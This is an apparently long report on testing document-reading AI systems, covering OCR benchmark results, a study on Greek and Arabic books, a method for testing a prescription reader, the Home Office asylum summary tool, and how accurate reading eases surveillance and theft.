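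| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.83 | 92.73 | 74.60 | 73.0 |
| OvisOCR3 | 96.74 | 93.63 | 82.31 | 88.8 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.58 | 92.29 | 75.10 | 69.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.34 | 93.19 | 65.44 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.70 | 86.86 | 80.56 | 86.4 |

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a specialist document model, scores 31 points lower on PureDocBench than on OmniDocBench. Both benchmarks use the same scoring framework, so a change of formula can't explain the drop. Harder pages probably aren't the whole explanation, because Qwen3.8-Max, a general model, loses only 13 points. New content and layouts seem to lower PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's score much more than bad photographs of familiar kinds of page do. It scores 93.19 on recaptured OmniDocBench pages but 70.52 on the clean versions of PureDocBench's pages.

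Developers may have tuned specialist models to pages like OmniDocBench's, or pages written by language models may suit general models unusually well. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Invented medical records may also lack the oddities of real ones.

Scores also vary between tests of photographed pages. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives its own system 95.24 on Real5 but 87.94 on Wild-OmniDocBench, whose photographs have problems such as glare and blur. Even repeating the same test can change the result. PureDocBench's developers scored PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 at 59.33, six points below its score in the table. That six-point difference is twice the gap between first and tenth place on the OmniDocBench list, so small differences between leading models there should carry little weight in a purchase.

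### Seven systems on Greek and Arabic books

*Reading or Guessing?*, a paper from Inria, tests systems on documents unlike those in the usual benchmarks: 90 pages of Ancient Greek from 30 editions printed between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, and 3,197 lines of Arabic from 15 books of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Greek pages combine several kinds of accent with dense layouts and notes in Latin, and Arabic letters change shape depending on the letters next to them.

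Five of the systems were vision-language models. LightOnOCR, DeepSeek-OCR and olmOCR-2 specialise in documents, and the two sizes of Qwen3-VL are general models. The other two systems were traditional recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, with a separate version for each language. Both versions of Kraken were trained on the same kind of print as the test, but Tesseract was trained mainly on synthetic or modern print.

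The table gives the median character error rate (CER) on the real scans. The last two columns show how many percentage points the CER rose for the median page or paragraph in a separate test with altered letters.

| System | Greek CER | Arabic CER | Greek, letters altered | Arabic, letters altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | 3.1% | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | 24.6% | +6.1 | +5.7 |
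| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | +12.6 | +14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | +12.6 | +23.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | +17.1 | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | +42.5 | +26.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | +16.9 | +10.6 |

Kraken did best on Arabic and tied with LightOnOCR on Greek, though Kraken got 53.4% of the Greek lines exactly right, compared with 27.3% for LightOnOCR. Tesseract, also a traditional recogniser, did worst on Arabic, so Kraken's advantage probably comes more from its training material than from its design.

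Median error rates also don't show rare, severe failures. LightOnOCR got stuck repeating text on 49 Arabic lines, where its character error rate (CER) averaged 6,894%. Those lines raised its mean CER on Arabic from 234% to 335%. Neither traditional system got stuck this way.

The researchers typeset new pages for the altered text, so they knew exactly what each page contained. A system that transcribes faithfully should copy nonsense as accurately as prose. Shuffling the words added at most 1.65 points to any system's median CER. In the hardest letter test, the researchers scrambled the letters of a sentence across its words but kept the length of each word. This raised the vision-language models' CER by 10.6 to 42.5 points, compared with 2.5 to 6.1 points for the traditional systems.

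The language prior may be the cause, or the models may just be bad at unfamiliar sequences of letters. Either weakness is a concern for documents full of serial numbers and rare surnames.

### Remedies that changed direction

The researchers then tried four ways to reduce the errors without retraining the models. M3ID subtracts what a model predicts without the image, and visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts what it predicts from a noisy copy of it. The third method restricted the output to the right alphabet. In the fourth, Qwen3-VL-8B corrected the finished transcript without seeing the page. The table shows the change in median CER, in percentage points, for the two Qwen models. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

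| Remedy | Greek, 2B | Greek, 8B | Arabic, 2B | Arabic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| VCD | +0.25* | +0.13* | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| Restricted alphabet | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Correction from text alone | −0.28 | −0.02* | +0.87* | +2.38 |

M3ID helped both models on Greek and harmed both on Arabic. VCD helped both on Arabic and had no clear effect on Greek. Each method was compared with greedy search, so the improvements don't come from removing randomness, which was the objection to VCD's earlier results on photographs. But VCD made another model, olmOCR-2, worse on Greek and left it about the same on Arabic.

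The other remedies were no more dependable. Restricting the alphabet hurt every vision-language model on Greek. On Arabic, it barely affected four of the five but raised DeepSeek-OCR's CER by 79.2 points. Correcting from text alone improved four of the seven systems on Greek but worsened six on Arabic, including Kraken, whose median CER rose by 4.5 points from 3.1%.

The researchers measured image gain, the amount by which seeing the image raises a token's log-probability, but it didn't correctly predict which model the remedy M3ID would help. M3ID amplifies image gain, so it should work best where wrong words have a low gain. On Greek, olmOCR-2's wrong words had a lower gain than its accent errors, while Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words had a higher gain. Yet M3ID helped Qwen3-VL-8B but not olmOCR-2. This doesn't refute the theory behind M3ID, because the comparison was between two kinds of error,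 not between each error and the correct word. But it does suggest that even measuring a model's token probabilities is a weak substitute for trying the method on the documents in question.

Yuan and colleagues' decoding method gained between 0.7 and 2.5 points on DocVQA, with one model. In the Inria study, a gain of about that size became a loss when the documents changed but the model and method stayed the same. An office therefore can't infer from the DocVQA result that the method would reduce errors on its own forms. To find out, it would have to run its own model on its own pages, with and without the method.

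Average gains also conceal losses. M3ID lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's median CER on Greek, but while 59 pages improved, 30 got worse.

### Limits of the Greek and Arabic study

The reversal may not be due to the two scripts. The models read whole pages of Greek, with about 190 words each, but single lines of Arabic, with about ten words each. M3ID's correction grows as the answer gets longer, and noise may affect small letters on a full page differently from large letters in a cropped line. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of language, so it doesn't establish that M3ID suits Greek and VCD suits Arabic. A benchmark score may still not carry over to a buyer's documents, since documents also differ in length and layout.

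On the Greek scans, Kraken had an advantage because it received the correct outline of every line, while the vision-language models had to find the lines themselves on pages reduced to about one megapixel. But the scoring penalised Kraken for correctly reading page numbers and headings that the reference transcript left out. The Arabic comparison is fairer because every system received the same cropped lines, and Kraken's lead was larger there.

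The vision-language models were also fairly small, with at most eight billion parameters, and none had been trained specifically on these collections. A larger model, or one trained on the same material as Kraken, might have outperformed it.

### When results do carry over

Some findings held in both languages. No system beat Kraken on median CER, and altered letters always hurt the vision-language models more than the traditional systems. Such general patterns may transfer better than the exact benefit of any one remedy.

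*OCRBench v2* also includes a private set of 1,500 images, which model developers could not have trained on. Its abstract reports consistent trends across the public and private sets, which makes it less likely that memorised answers explain the public scores. But both sets test the same kinds of task, so this consistency is little evidence of how well a model would read a hospital's forms.

Broader training seems to help a great deal. OvisOCR3 has the same 0.8 billion parameters as OvisOCR2, but it learned a wider range of tasks from larger models, and its developers focused on multilingual and photographed pages. The gap between its scores on Latin and non-Latin scripts in MDPBench is 1.5 points, down from 23.7 for OvisOCR2. Its loss between clean and recaptured pages in PureDocBench fell from 15.04 points to 7.84. Its score on OmniDocBench, which is nearly solved, rose by only 0.16 points,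 so a model can become much more robust with little change in its score on such a benchmark.

Larger models help less consistently. In the PureDocBench results, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 12.8 points lower on recaptured pages than on clean ones. The drop was 6.2 points for the version with 27 billion parameters and 6.4 for the largest, with 397 billion. But the largest model still scored only 62.70 on the recaptured pages, slightly below the version with four billion parameters, which lost more points but had scored higher on the clean pages.

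## How to test a system on the documents it will be used on

A system that scores well on a benchmark may do worse on other documents, so institutions need to test it on their own. Yuan and colleagues asked for such a test but didn't describe one. Suppose a hospital pharmacy is thinking of using a vision-language model to copy handwritten prescriptions into its dispensing software.

### Deciding what the test is for

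The pharmacy should first write down what will happen to each of the model's readings. If the software prints a label straight from the model's output, every misread dose goes on a bottle. If a pharmacist compares each entry with the paper first, the pharmacy has to test the model and the pharmacist together to measure how many errors get past both.

This step also determines which fields are critical. For dispensing, they include the patient's name, the drug, the dose, the frequency and the duration. A researcher counting antibiotic prescriptions needs only the drug and the date, and could tolerate an error rate of a few per cent. The same model could therefore pass the researcher's test and fail the pharmacy's.

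### Choosing and labelling the pages

The test pages should be a random sample of what arrives, such as every fiftieth prescription over several months, including nights and weekends. If the supplier or an enthusiastic manager picks them, they will probably be too clean. But a random sample contains few examples of rare, difficult kinds. If 2% of prescriptions come by fax, 300 random pages will include about six faxes. The pharmacy should collect another hundred faxes, report their error rate separately, and give faxes a weight of 2% in the overall average.

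If staff adjust a prompt until it works on 50 pages, its score on those pages will overstate how well it works on others. The final test needs pages that nobody has used to adjust the prompt.

Competing systems should also be tested on the same images. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) describes a comparison that was misleading because they weren't. In early tests of a prescription reader for phones, two OCR engines read photographs from separate sessions. The older engine found 46% of the medications and the newer one only 21% to 25%, which made it seem that better OCR made the results worse. When both engines read the same stored photographs, the older one found 3% and the newer one 8%, a difference too small to be conclusive. Jayaraman withdrew the earlier claim.

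People then have to write down the correct value of every critical field. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) did this in *RxScribe Bench* for 200 real prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Two annotators worked separately on each prescription, and a reviewer resolved their disagreements without knowing who had written what. They also labelled each field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible, so legible and illegible writing can be scored separately.

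The two annotators agreed exactly on 96% of the entries. That is good for handwriting but a problem for a pharmacy that wants to verify an error rate of 0.1%, because the answer key could easily contain more mistakes than that. Someone should recheck the page whenever the model and the key differ. Rechecking won't catch a mistake that both share, so annotators should work without seeing the model's output.

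### Four scores for one prescription

Setting a separate limit for each kind of error is safer than weighting errors by consequence and adding them into one score. If an invented drug counts for 100 penalty points and a wrong clinic address for one, a system that invents one drug ranks above a system that gets 101 addresses wrong, which few pharmacists would accept.

Jayaraman ranks inventing a medication as the worst failure, followed by giving the wrong frequency or duration for a real one, then omitting one, and last, failing to read anything and not telling the user. Omission ranks lower because the user still has the paper prescription. This ranking is a design choice for a reminder app, not a clinical finding. In a pharmacy where nobody rechecks the paper, omitting a heart drug could be as bad as inventing one.

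RxScribe Bench keeps the different kinds of failure apart with four scores:

- Correctness is an F1 score, so wrong entries and missing entries both lower it.
- Hallucination counts invented content in three tiers. The most serious tier covers invented drugs and wrong active ingredients for real drugs. The middle tier covers clinical details such as a diagnosis or a laboratory test, and the lowest covers administrative details such as the prescriber's registration.
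- Engagement measures how often the model attempts a field that has something in it, and how often it leaves an empty field empty.
- Robustness compares the model's performance on clear fields with its performance on hard ones, meaning those that the annotators labelled partial or blurred.

Somil and colleagues gave four models the page image and a list of fields to fill in, with no examples or separate OCR transcript. Each model read every prescription three times, for a total of 600 readings per model. The table's counts of invented entries are totals across each model's 600 readings.

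| | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark 1.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all fields | 68.1% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 61.7% |
| Correctness, medicines only | 57.8% | 55.1% | 49.5% | 47.1% |
| Invented: medication | 600 | 530 | 446 | 549 |
| Invented: clinical | 790 | 833 | 595 | 892 |
| Invented: administrative | 381 | 474 | 325 | 770 |
| Hard fields attempted | 77.8% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
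| Empty fields left empty | 92.6% | 82.9% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| Score on clear fields | 69.5% | 69.5% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Score on hard fields | 49.2% | 51.0% | 48.1% | 46.4% |

A pharmacy that looked only at correctness would choose GPT-5.6, which made the most errors in the most dangerous tier, an average of one per prescription. Muse Spark 1.2 made 26% fewer of these errors but missed more of what was on the page. If a pharmacist fills in whatever the model misses, Muse Spark could be the safer choice. None of the four models seems fit to use unchecked. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the pharmacy would need new results.

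The count of medication errors is hard to use, however, because the paper doesn't separate misreadings from wrong ingredients. Prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model has to supply the active ingredient itself. Most errors in this tier were wrong ingredients, which reflect gaps in knowledge rather than misreading. A pharmacy that already looks up ingredients in a database could drop that field, and the ranking might change.

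Part of the gap of 20 to 29 points between medicines and everything else comes from the grading. A medicine entry had to be right to earn any credit, which is sensible for a dose, whereas other fields got partial credit for a near miss.

The treatment of blanks is more debatable. Somil and colleagues score a blank in a hard field as zero, the same as a wrong answer, because the annotators had managed to read every one of those fields. This is fair as a measure of reading ability, but the pharmacy should penalise a wrong dose more than a blank, since its staff can see that a field is blank.

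A test should still count complete failures. On the largest image in the set, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 produced output in the wrong format all three times, and Somil and colleagues scored those readings as zero. Dropping the image would have made both models look slightly better than they were.

All 2,400 readings cost about $285, so the main expense of such a test is probably paying people to redact and label the pages.

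### When the system may decline

A system that can decline a page needs two scores. Coverage is the share of readings that it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all}}\qquad\text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{accepted and wrong}}{\text{accepted}}$$

If a model is given 1,000 doses to read, declines 200 and misreads four of the other 800, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 0.5%. Declining more could reduce the risk, but staff would then have to read more doses themselves.

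Many systems use a confidence threshold to decide what to decline. In Jayaraman's phone app, an OCR engine transcribes a photograph of a prescription and calculates an average confidence for the page. If the average is below 0.87, the app asks for a new photograph. Otherwise, a small language model picks out the medications, and a set of rules removes any that the transcript doesn't support. The user can turn the rest into reminders.

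The test used 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, six typed and nine handwritten. The drug names were readable in the transcript for 27 photographs and unreadable for the other 22. Jayaraman compared the threshold with a simpler rule that accepts a photograph if the software finds at least one line that looks like a prescription. Selective risk in the table is the share of accepted photographs with an unreadable drug name.

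| Rule for accepting a photograph | Coverage | Selective risk | Readable photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of at least 0.87 | 73% | 42% | 22% |
| At least one prescription line found | 69% | 21% | 0% |
| Average confidence, stricter threshold (0.91) | 41% | 0% | 26% |

With the 0.87 threshold, the app accepted many bad photographs and rejected some good ones. The software found no prescription line in 15 photographs, but 11 of those still passed.

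The reason is that the threshold applies to an average over all the characters on the page. Suppose a page has 570 characters of clinic details that the engine reads with 0.95 confidence and a 30-character drug line that it reads with 0.40. The average is

$$\frac{570\times0.95+30\times0.40}{600}=0.92$$

so the page passes even though the only line that matters is probably wrong. If the engine misses the drug line altogether, the average rises to 0.95, because the missing line has no characters to lower it.

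The pharmacy should therefore look for a confidence score for each critical field and check on its own pages that low scores go with errors. It should choose the threshold on one set of pages and measure coverage and selective risk on another. Jayaraman's results are weaker here because the 0.87 threshold came from earlier photographs of the same 15 prescriptions. The sample is also too small to show that the simpler rule is better, since the uncertainty ranges for both of its improvements reach zero.

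### A comparison with current practice

Before the pharmacy decides how many errors are too many, it needs to know how many its staff make now. It can have them process the test pages in the usual way, without telling them which pages those are, and score their entries against the same key. A second group should work with the new system so that the pharmacy can also measure how often staff catch the system's mistakes.

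*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a comparison that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, ran with staff before it introduced an AI tool for asylum cases. The tool summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The trial is a useful example of how to test AI in decisions about people's rights, but it provides little evidence about reading images because the tool works from text, not scans.

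The trial had two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not, and in the second the numbers were 45 and 15. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without it. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions, and similar proportions from the two groups met the quality standard.

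Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore tested the tool only with this screening in place, and could not measure how often a caseworker would notice a fault or how a fault would affect the decision.

Other gaps are smaller. The Home Office didn't publish the number of decisions in the quality sample, so readers can't calculate how large a difference in quality the sample might have missed. It chose the two offices because they were available, and it measured time savings from caseworkers' own logs. It compared outcomes for the most common nationality but had too few cases to do so for all groups. It interviewed people to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people who rely too much on a tool may not realise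 it.

The summaries also had no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. The designers left references out to keep the trial simple. Of the caseworkers who answered the survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. Ministers say that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document, but the time saved is time spent reviewing the transcript. Caseworkers said that the summary refreshed their memory, so they may instead have read the transcript once and saved time when they came back to it. The trial didn't record how much of each transcript people read, which would have shown which explanation was right.

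### The summaries in live use

The Home Office recommended monitoring the tool continuously after any wider rollout. It went live for all asylum caseworkers on 27 April 2026. A day later, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the approach to its ongoing evaluation was still "being set out" (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

Results from the first months are worse than those from the trial. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again. Even if only those 30 count, the failure rate is 15%. The figures come from freedom of information replies, which Illingworth sets out in detail. The replies list 139 passes, which leaves 19 summaries without a stated result.

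The 9% and the 22% measure different things, so they don't show that the tool got worse between the trial and the live service. In the trial, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores two or less for consistency. Reviewers also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that can't make it fail. The new criteria are therefore stricter in one way and more lenient in another. A summary of an asylum claim ought to fail if it omits a key fact.

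*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That figure rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the ministry hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The percentage matters less than whether the 203 summaries checked were a random sample, and what happened to faulty summaries that nobody checked. If the sample was random, the true failure rate probably lies between 17% and 28%, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000, and that range is precise enough to act on.

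Caseworkers can report bad summaries by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. The specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries over about the same period, so these reports are no substitute for checking a sample.

More evidence exists or may be coming. In June 2026, the UK's information regulator ruled that the ministry could withhold the information a requester had sought about the evaluation of its trials (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The ministry has since said it is committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The immigration inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing what to inspect next year.

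EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* adds that the campaigners found no gain in overall speed. The monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Many things affect those figures, so they are weak evidence that the tool doesn't save time. Still, saving 23 minutes on one task may not shorten the whole process.

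### A pass mark and the pages needed to support it

The Home Office's published evaluation doesn't give a failure rate at which the ministry would have abandoned the tool. Without one, almost any result can seem good enough, especially to people who have already paid for the system. Before it sees any results, the pharmacy should write down the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error, the lowest acceptable coverage, and the name of the person who will reject the system if it fails.

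Current practice is a natural starting point for these limits, but it may be too low a standard. EIN reported that an inspection of asylum casework in the second half of 2025 found that decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" as the backlog shrank. A tool should not pass just because it matches decisions of that quality.

Say the pharmacy decides that the model may misread at most 0.1% of critical fields. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in $n$ fields is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

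$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 3,000 fields without an error supports an error rate limit of 0.1%, because a higher true rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. A test of 100 fields without an error only shows that the rate is probably below 3%, which would still allow nearly 30 wrong doses per thousand.

A clean result is a demanding standard. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 fields without an error only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the same limit:

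| Fields tested | Most errors allowed | Chance that a model with a 0.05% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 79% |

The pharmacy must choose the size of the test in advance. If it starts with 3,000 fields, finds an error and keeps adding pages until the error rate looks better, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

All this assumes that every field is an independent test, which is rarely true of fields on one page. If a doctor's handwriting is terrible or the scan is crooked, the drug, the dose and the duration may all be wrong together. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which for $m$ fields per page and a correlation of $\rho$ between them is

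$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 10 fields per page and a correlation of 0.2, $D$ is 2.8, so the 3,000 fields from 300 pages give only as much information as about 1,071 independent fields. If the test finds no errors, it supports an upper limit on the error rate of 3/1,071, or about 0.28%, nearly three times the rate the pharmacy wanted. If the fields on each page are either all right or all wrong, the sample is equivalent to 300 independent fields and supports a limit of only 1%.

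To get back to 0.1%, the pharmacy would need 8,400 clean fields from 840 pages. It could halve the labelling by checking fewer fields per page on more pages. With three fields per page, $D$ falls to 1.4, and 4,200 clean fields from 1,400 pages are enough. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, which the pharmacy should replace with an estimate from a small trial. Errors may also be correlated across prescriptions by the same doctor, so the sample needs many doctors as well as many pages.

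Jayaraman accounts for this by calculating uncertainty from documents instead of individual photographs. In one early test, the system found 25% of the medications. Treating every result as independent gave a range of 12% to 45%, while resampling whole documents widened it to 5% to 50%. In another test the two methods gave almost the same range, so the size of the correction depends on the data.

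Resampling doesn't help when a test finds no errors, because every new sample drawn from the results will also have none. The latest version of Jayaraman's app suggested no invented medications for the 49 photographs. But the photographs show only 15 different prescriptions. Even if those were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an invented medication on up to 18% of prescriptions.

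### After an update

A passing result applies only to the system the pharmacy tested. Results can change with a new model version, prompt, scanner or prescription form, or when a change to one part of the system leaves another part out of date.

In November 2026, Jayaraman rebuilt the phone app. The new version no longer mangled sloping lines of handwriting, and it used a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to reread the prescription lines and pick out the medications. The app found 67% of the medications in the same photographs, up from 8%, but Jayaraman had designed the changes after seeing those photographs.

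The new app kept the 0.87 threshold, which caused 21 of its 25 remaining misses among handwritten medications. The app could read these 21, but the threshold rejected the photographs they were in. Without the threshold, the app would have found 72 of the 76 medications instead of 51, still without inventing any, but it would have made six errors in frequency or duration instead of three. Whether three more wrong instructions are acceptable in exchange for 21 more medications depends on the limits the user has set for each kind of error. Jayaraman kept the threshold as a precaution.

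A safeguard can introduce errors. An older version of the app replaced the model's frequency and duration with any numbers within 50 characters of the drug's name. This rule was meant to correct invented numbers, but the 50 characters often reached the next drug's line. In one case, a five-day course of cetirizine became three days because the azithromycin next to it was for three days. In three variants of the app, the rule caused seven of the eight frequency and duration errors on correctly named drugs. Jayaraman recommends testing a safeguard again whenever another one is added before or after it.

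For such retests, the pharmacy can keep a fixed set of pages and run every new version of the system on it. If results get worse, the update is the likely cause, because the pages haven't changed. But a fixed set becomes outdated, and staff may gradually tune the system to it. The pharmacy also needs a fresh random sample every month or so to check whether the prescriptions have changed.

### Testing on documents that few people may see

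The best test pages are often the ones an institution has most reason to keep private. Testing on them properly exposes them to more people, because annotators and reviewers need access. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the pages also leave the institution. Several methods can reduce this exposure, but each weakens the test.

One option is to redact real pages. Somil and colleagues removed patients' names, addresses, contact details and identification numbers by hand before any annotator or model saw the prescriptions, which were then reviewed a second time for anything left over. The handwriting and layout stayed real. But a patient's name is a critical field, and a test without names can't show whether a model confuses two patients. Redacted pages may also still identify someone through a rare diagnosis combined with a clinic and a date.

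Synthetic pages contain no real patients, and their makers know the right answers. They can also include deliberate traps, such as the doctors and clinics with drug-like names in Jayaraman's invented prescriptions, or the phone number placed next to a patient's vital signs. Jayaraman wrote all the handwritten ones, imitating haste for the "poor" handwriting, so they lack the variety of handwriting that a real pharmacy receives. A larger collection, MIRAGE, has 743,118 simulated prescriptions from 1,133 doctors across India, according to Jayaraman. But doctors may write more carefully when simulating a prescription than when patients are waiting.

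Synthetic pages that share a template can also let a model succeed for the wrong reason, for example by expecting the dose in a particular place. One way to check for this is occlusion, which means covering parts of a page to see which ones affect the answer. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for explaining the output of document models and found occlusion the most reliable overall. It also found that models may rely on features unrelated to the task.

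The remaining option is to test real, complete pages on the institution's own computers, as the researchers with the Uruguayan archive did. The pages can then keep their names without leaving the building, but fewer models can be tested. Saifullah and colleagues note that many specialised document models are small enough to run in-house. The largest commercial models usually run only on their suppliers' servers, so the pharmacy can't test them this way. Small devices limit the choice further. Jayaraman's improved app needed about a minute per photograph, up from 12 seconds, and more than three times as much memory.

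Local testing also makes the results hard for outsiders to verify. If the pharmacy reports an error rate of 0.1% on pages that nobody else may see, patients have to trust that figure. The pharmacy could invite an independent auditor to draw the sample and score the results on site, so that only the totals leave the building. It could also use synthetic pages to set up the system and reject bad candidates, then save the real prescriptions for the final test so that few people read them.

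## What accurate document reading makes easier to misuse

A pharmacy can establish through testing that a system rarely puts the wrong dose beside a patient's name. The same accuracy would help a thief extract patients' details from a stolen archive of prescriptions, so testing reduces the harm from misread documents but not from the misuse of correctly read ones.

### How misreadings protect people

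Suppose a secret police force has seized a million pages of private letters and wants the 1,000 that mention an opposition group. Software flags the pages that seem to match, and an officer spends a minute on each one. The table compares two hypothetical systems. The worse one flags 90% of the relevant pages and 5% of the irrelevant ones, while the better one flags 95% and 0.5%.

| | Worse system | Better system |
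|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages found | 900 | 950 |
| Irrelevant pages flagged | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Hours to check all flagged pages | 848 | 99 |

The better system finds only 50 more pages, but it cuts the checking by 88%. One officer can finish in two and a half weeks instead of five months, which may decide whether the police do the work at all. This harm wouldn't show up in an accuracy test, because the better system scores higher on every measure.

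More accurate reading exposes the people the police are looking for, but it also reduces the risk to bystanders. If the police skip the checking and arrest the writer of every flagged page, the less accurate system endangers ten times as many uninvolved people.

### Public records that nobody could find

Anyone may read the record of a conviction in a county courthouse, but a stranger has to know which courthouse to visit and which file to request. Practical obscurity is the protection that records have because they are scattered or slow to read. The idea entered US freedom of information law in 1989 with the Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*.

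The case concerned the FBI's rap sheets (compiled criminal histories) on the Medico brothers. The requesters sued in 1979 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, two of the brothers died during the lawsuit and the FBI released their files. The FBI refused to release the rap sheet of Charles Medico, the last brother alive.

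All nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold the rap sheet. Police blotters and court files might already contain each entry, but the rap sheet brought the entries together. The court found that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information", a passage the Department of Justice quotes in its guidance. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, explains that people can have a privacy interest in the collected details because court records are difficult to find and reach.

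The ruling limits what the government has to release. It doesn't stop anyone from compiling a similar file from the scattered originals, which in 1989 would have taken months of travel and reading. Once courts put scans online and software can read them, the same work takes hours and the facts are no longer obscure.

Startups already gather records from thousands of government agencies and use AI to turn them into sales leads for firms that want government customers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). Two companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year. Records of what a town buys reveal little that is personal, and wider reading of them may even be beneficial, but people such as the clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660, must answer the requests while also handling budgets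 and tax disputes. Some states have responded with laws that make it easier to refuse requests, so residents may lose access because of these companies.

### What a million pages cost to read

A clerk who spends one minute on each page needs about 16,700 hours to read a million pages, or a little over eight years of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that costs about $417,000.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* gives speeds for an AI system that reads requested records and proposes redactions, the passages to black out before release. In one test, the system processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes, or about 2,326 pages an hour. At that rate, a million pages would take 18 days of continuous running. In another test, it processed about 1,620 pages an hour, at which a million pages would take 26 days. Several copies running in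 parallel would finish sooner.

HHS expects to save taxpayers millions of dollars but gives no price per page. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with long documents, reading every page at high resolution took about 1,050 tokens per page, so a million pages would take about 1.05 billion tokens. Assuming a supplier charges $1 per million tokens, reading them all would cost about $1,050. At ten times that price, the bill would still be a fortieth of the clerk's wages. This rough estimate leaves out scanning, the model's written output and human checking.

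Xu and colleagues warned that savings of this kind can enable surveillance. Checking makes the imbalance worse because an honest office has to pay people to check the output. HHS, for example, says its analysts check every suggestion. A blackmailer who wants a few damaging files can open only the most promising ones.

### Thefts from phones and company servers

In March 2023, the security company ESET found altered messaging apps that searched people's photo galleries for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who has the phrase has full control of the wallet, and some people keep theirs as a screenshot. Kaspersky, another security company, later found similar malware in both major app stores and named it SparkCat. According to Securelist's *Take my money* (2025), users had downloaded the infected apps from Google Play more than 242,000 times, but the number of people who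 lost money is unknown.

SparkCat used an ordinary OCR library from Google to pick out promising images and sent them to the thieves. The thieves could read the images themselves, so SparkCat didn't need a perfect transcript. Its makers had also allowed for OCR mistakes by giving it more than one way to select images.

Apple and Google removed the infected apps in February 2025, but in April 2026 Kaspersky (2026) reported a new variant of the malware in two apps on Apple's store and one on Google's. The Android version searched for words in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, while the iPhone version searched for English phrases and so could affect people in any region.

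*New Spyware “SparkKitty” Found on App Store and Play Store* (ThaiCERT, 2025) reports that SparkKitty, a related program, steals every image on the phone. Anyone who keeps the stolen images can process them again when a better model comes out, so a photograph of a handwritten note that today's OCR can't read is only temporarily protected.

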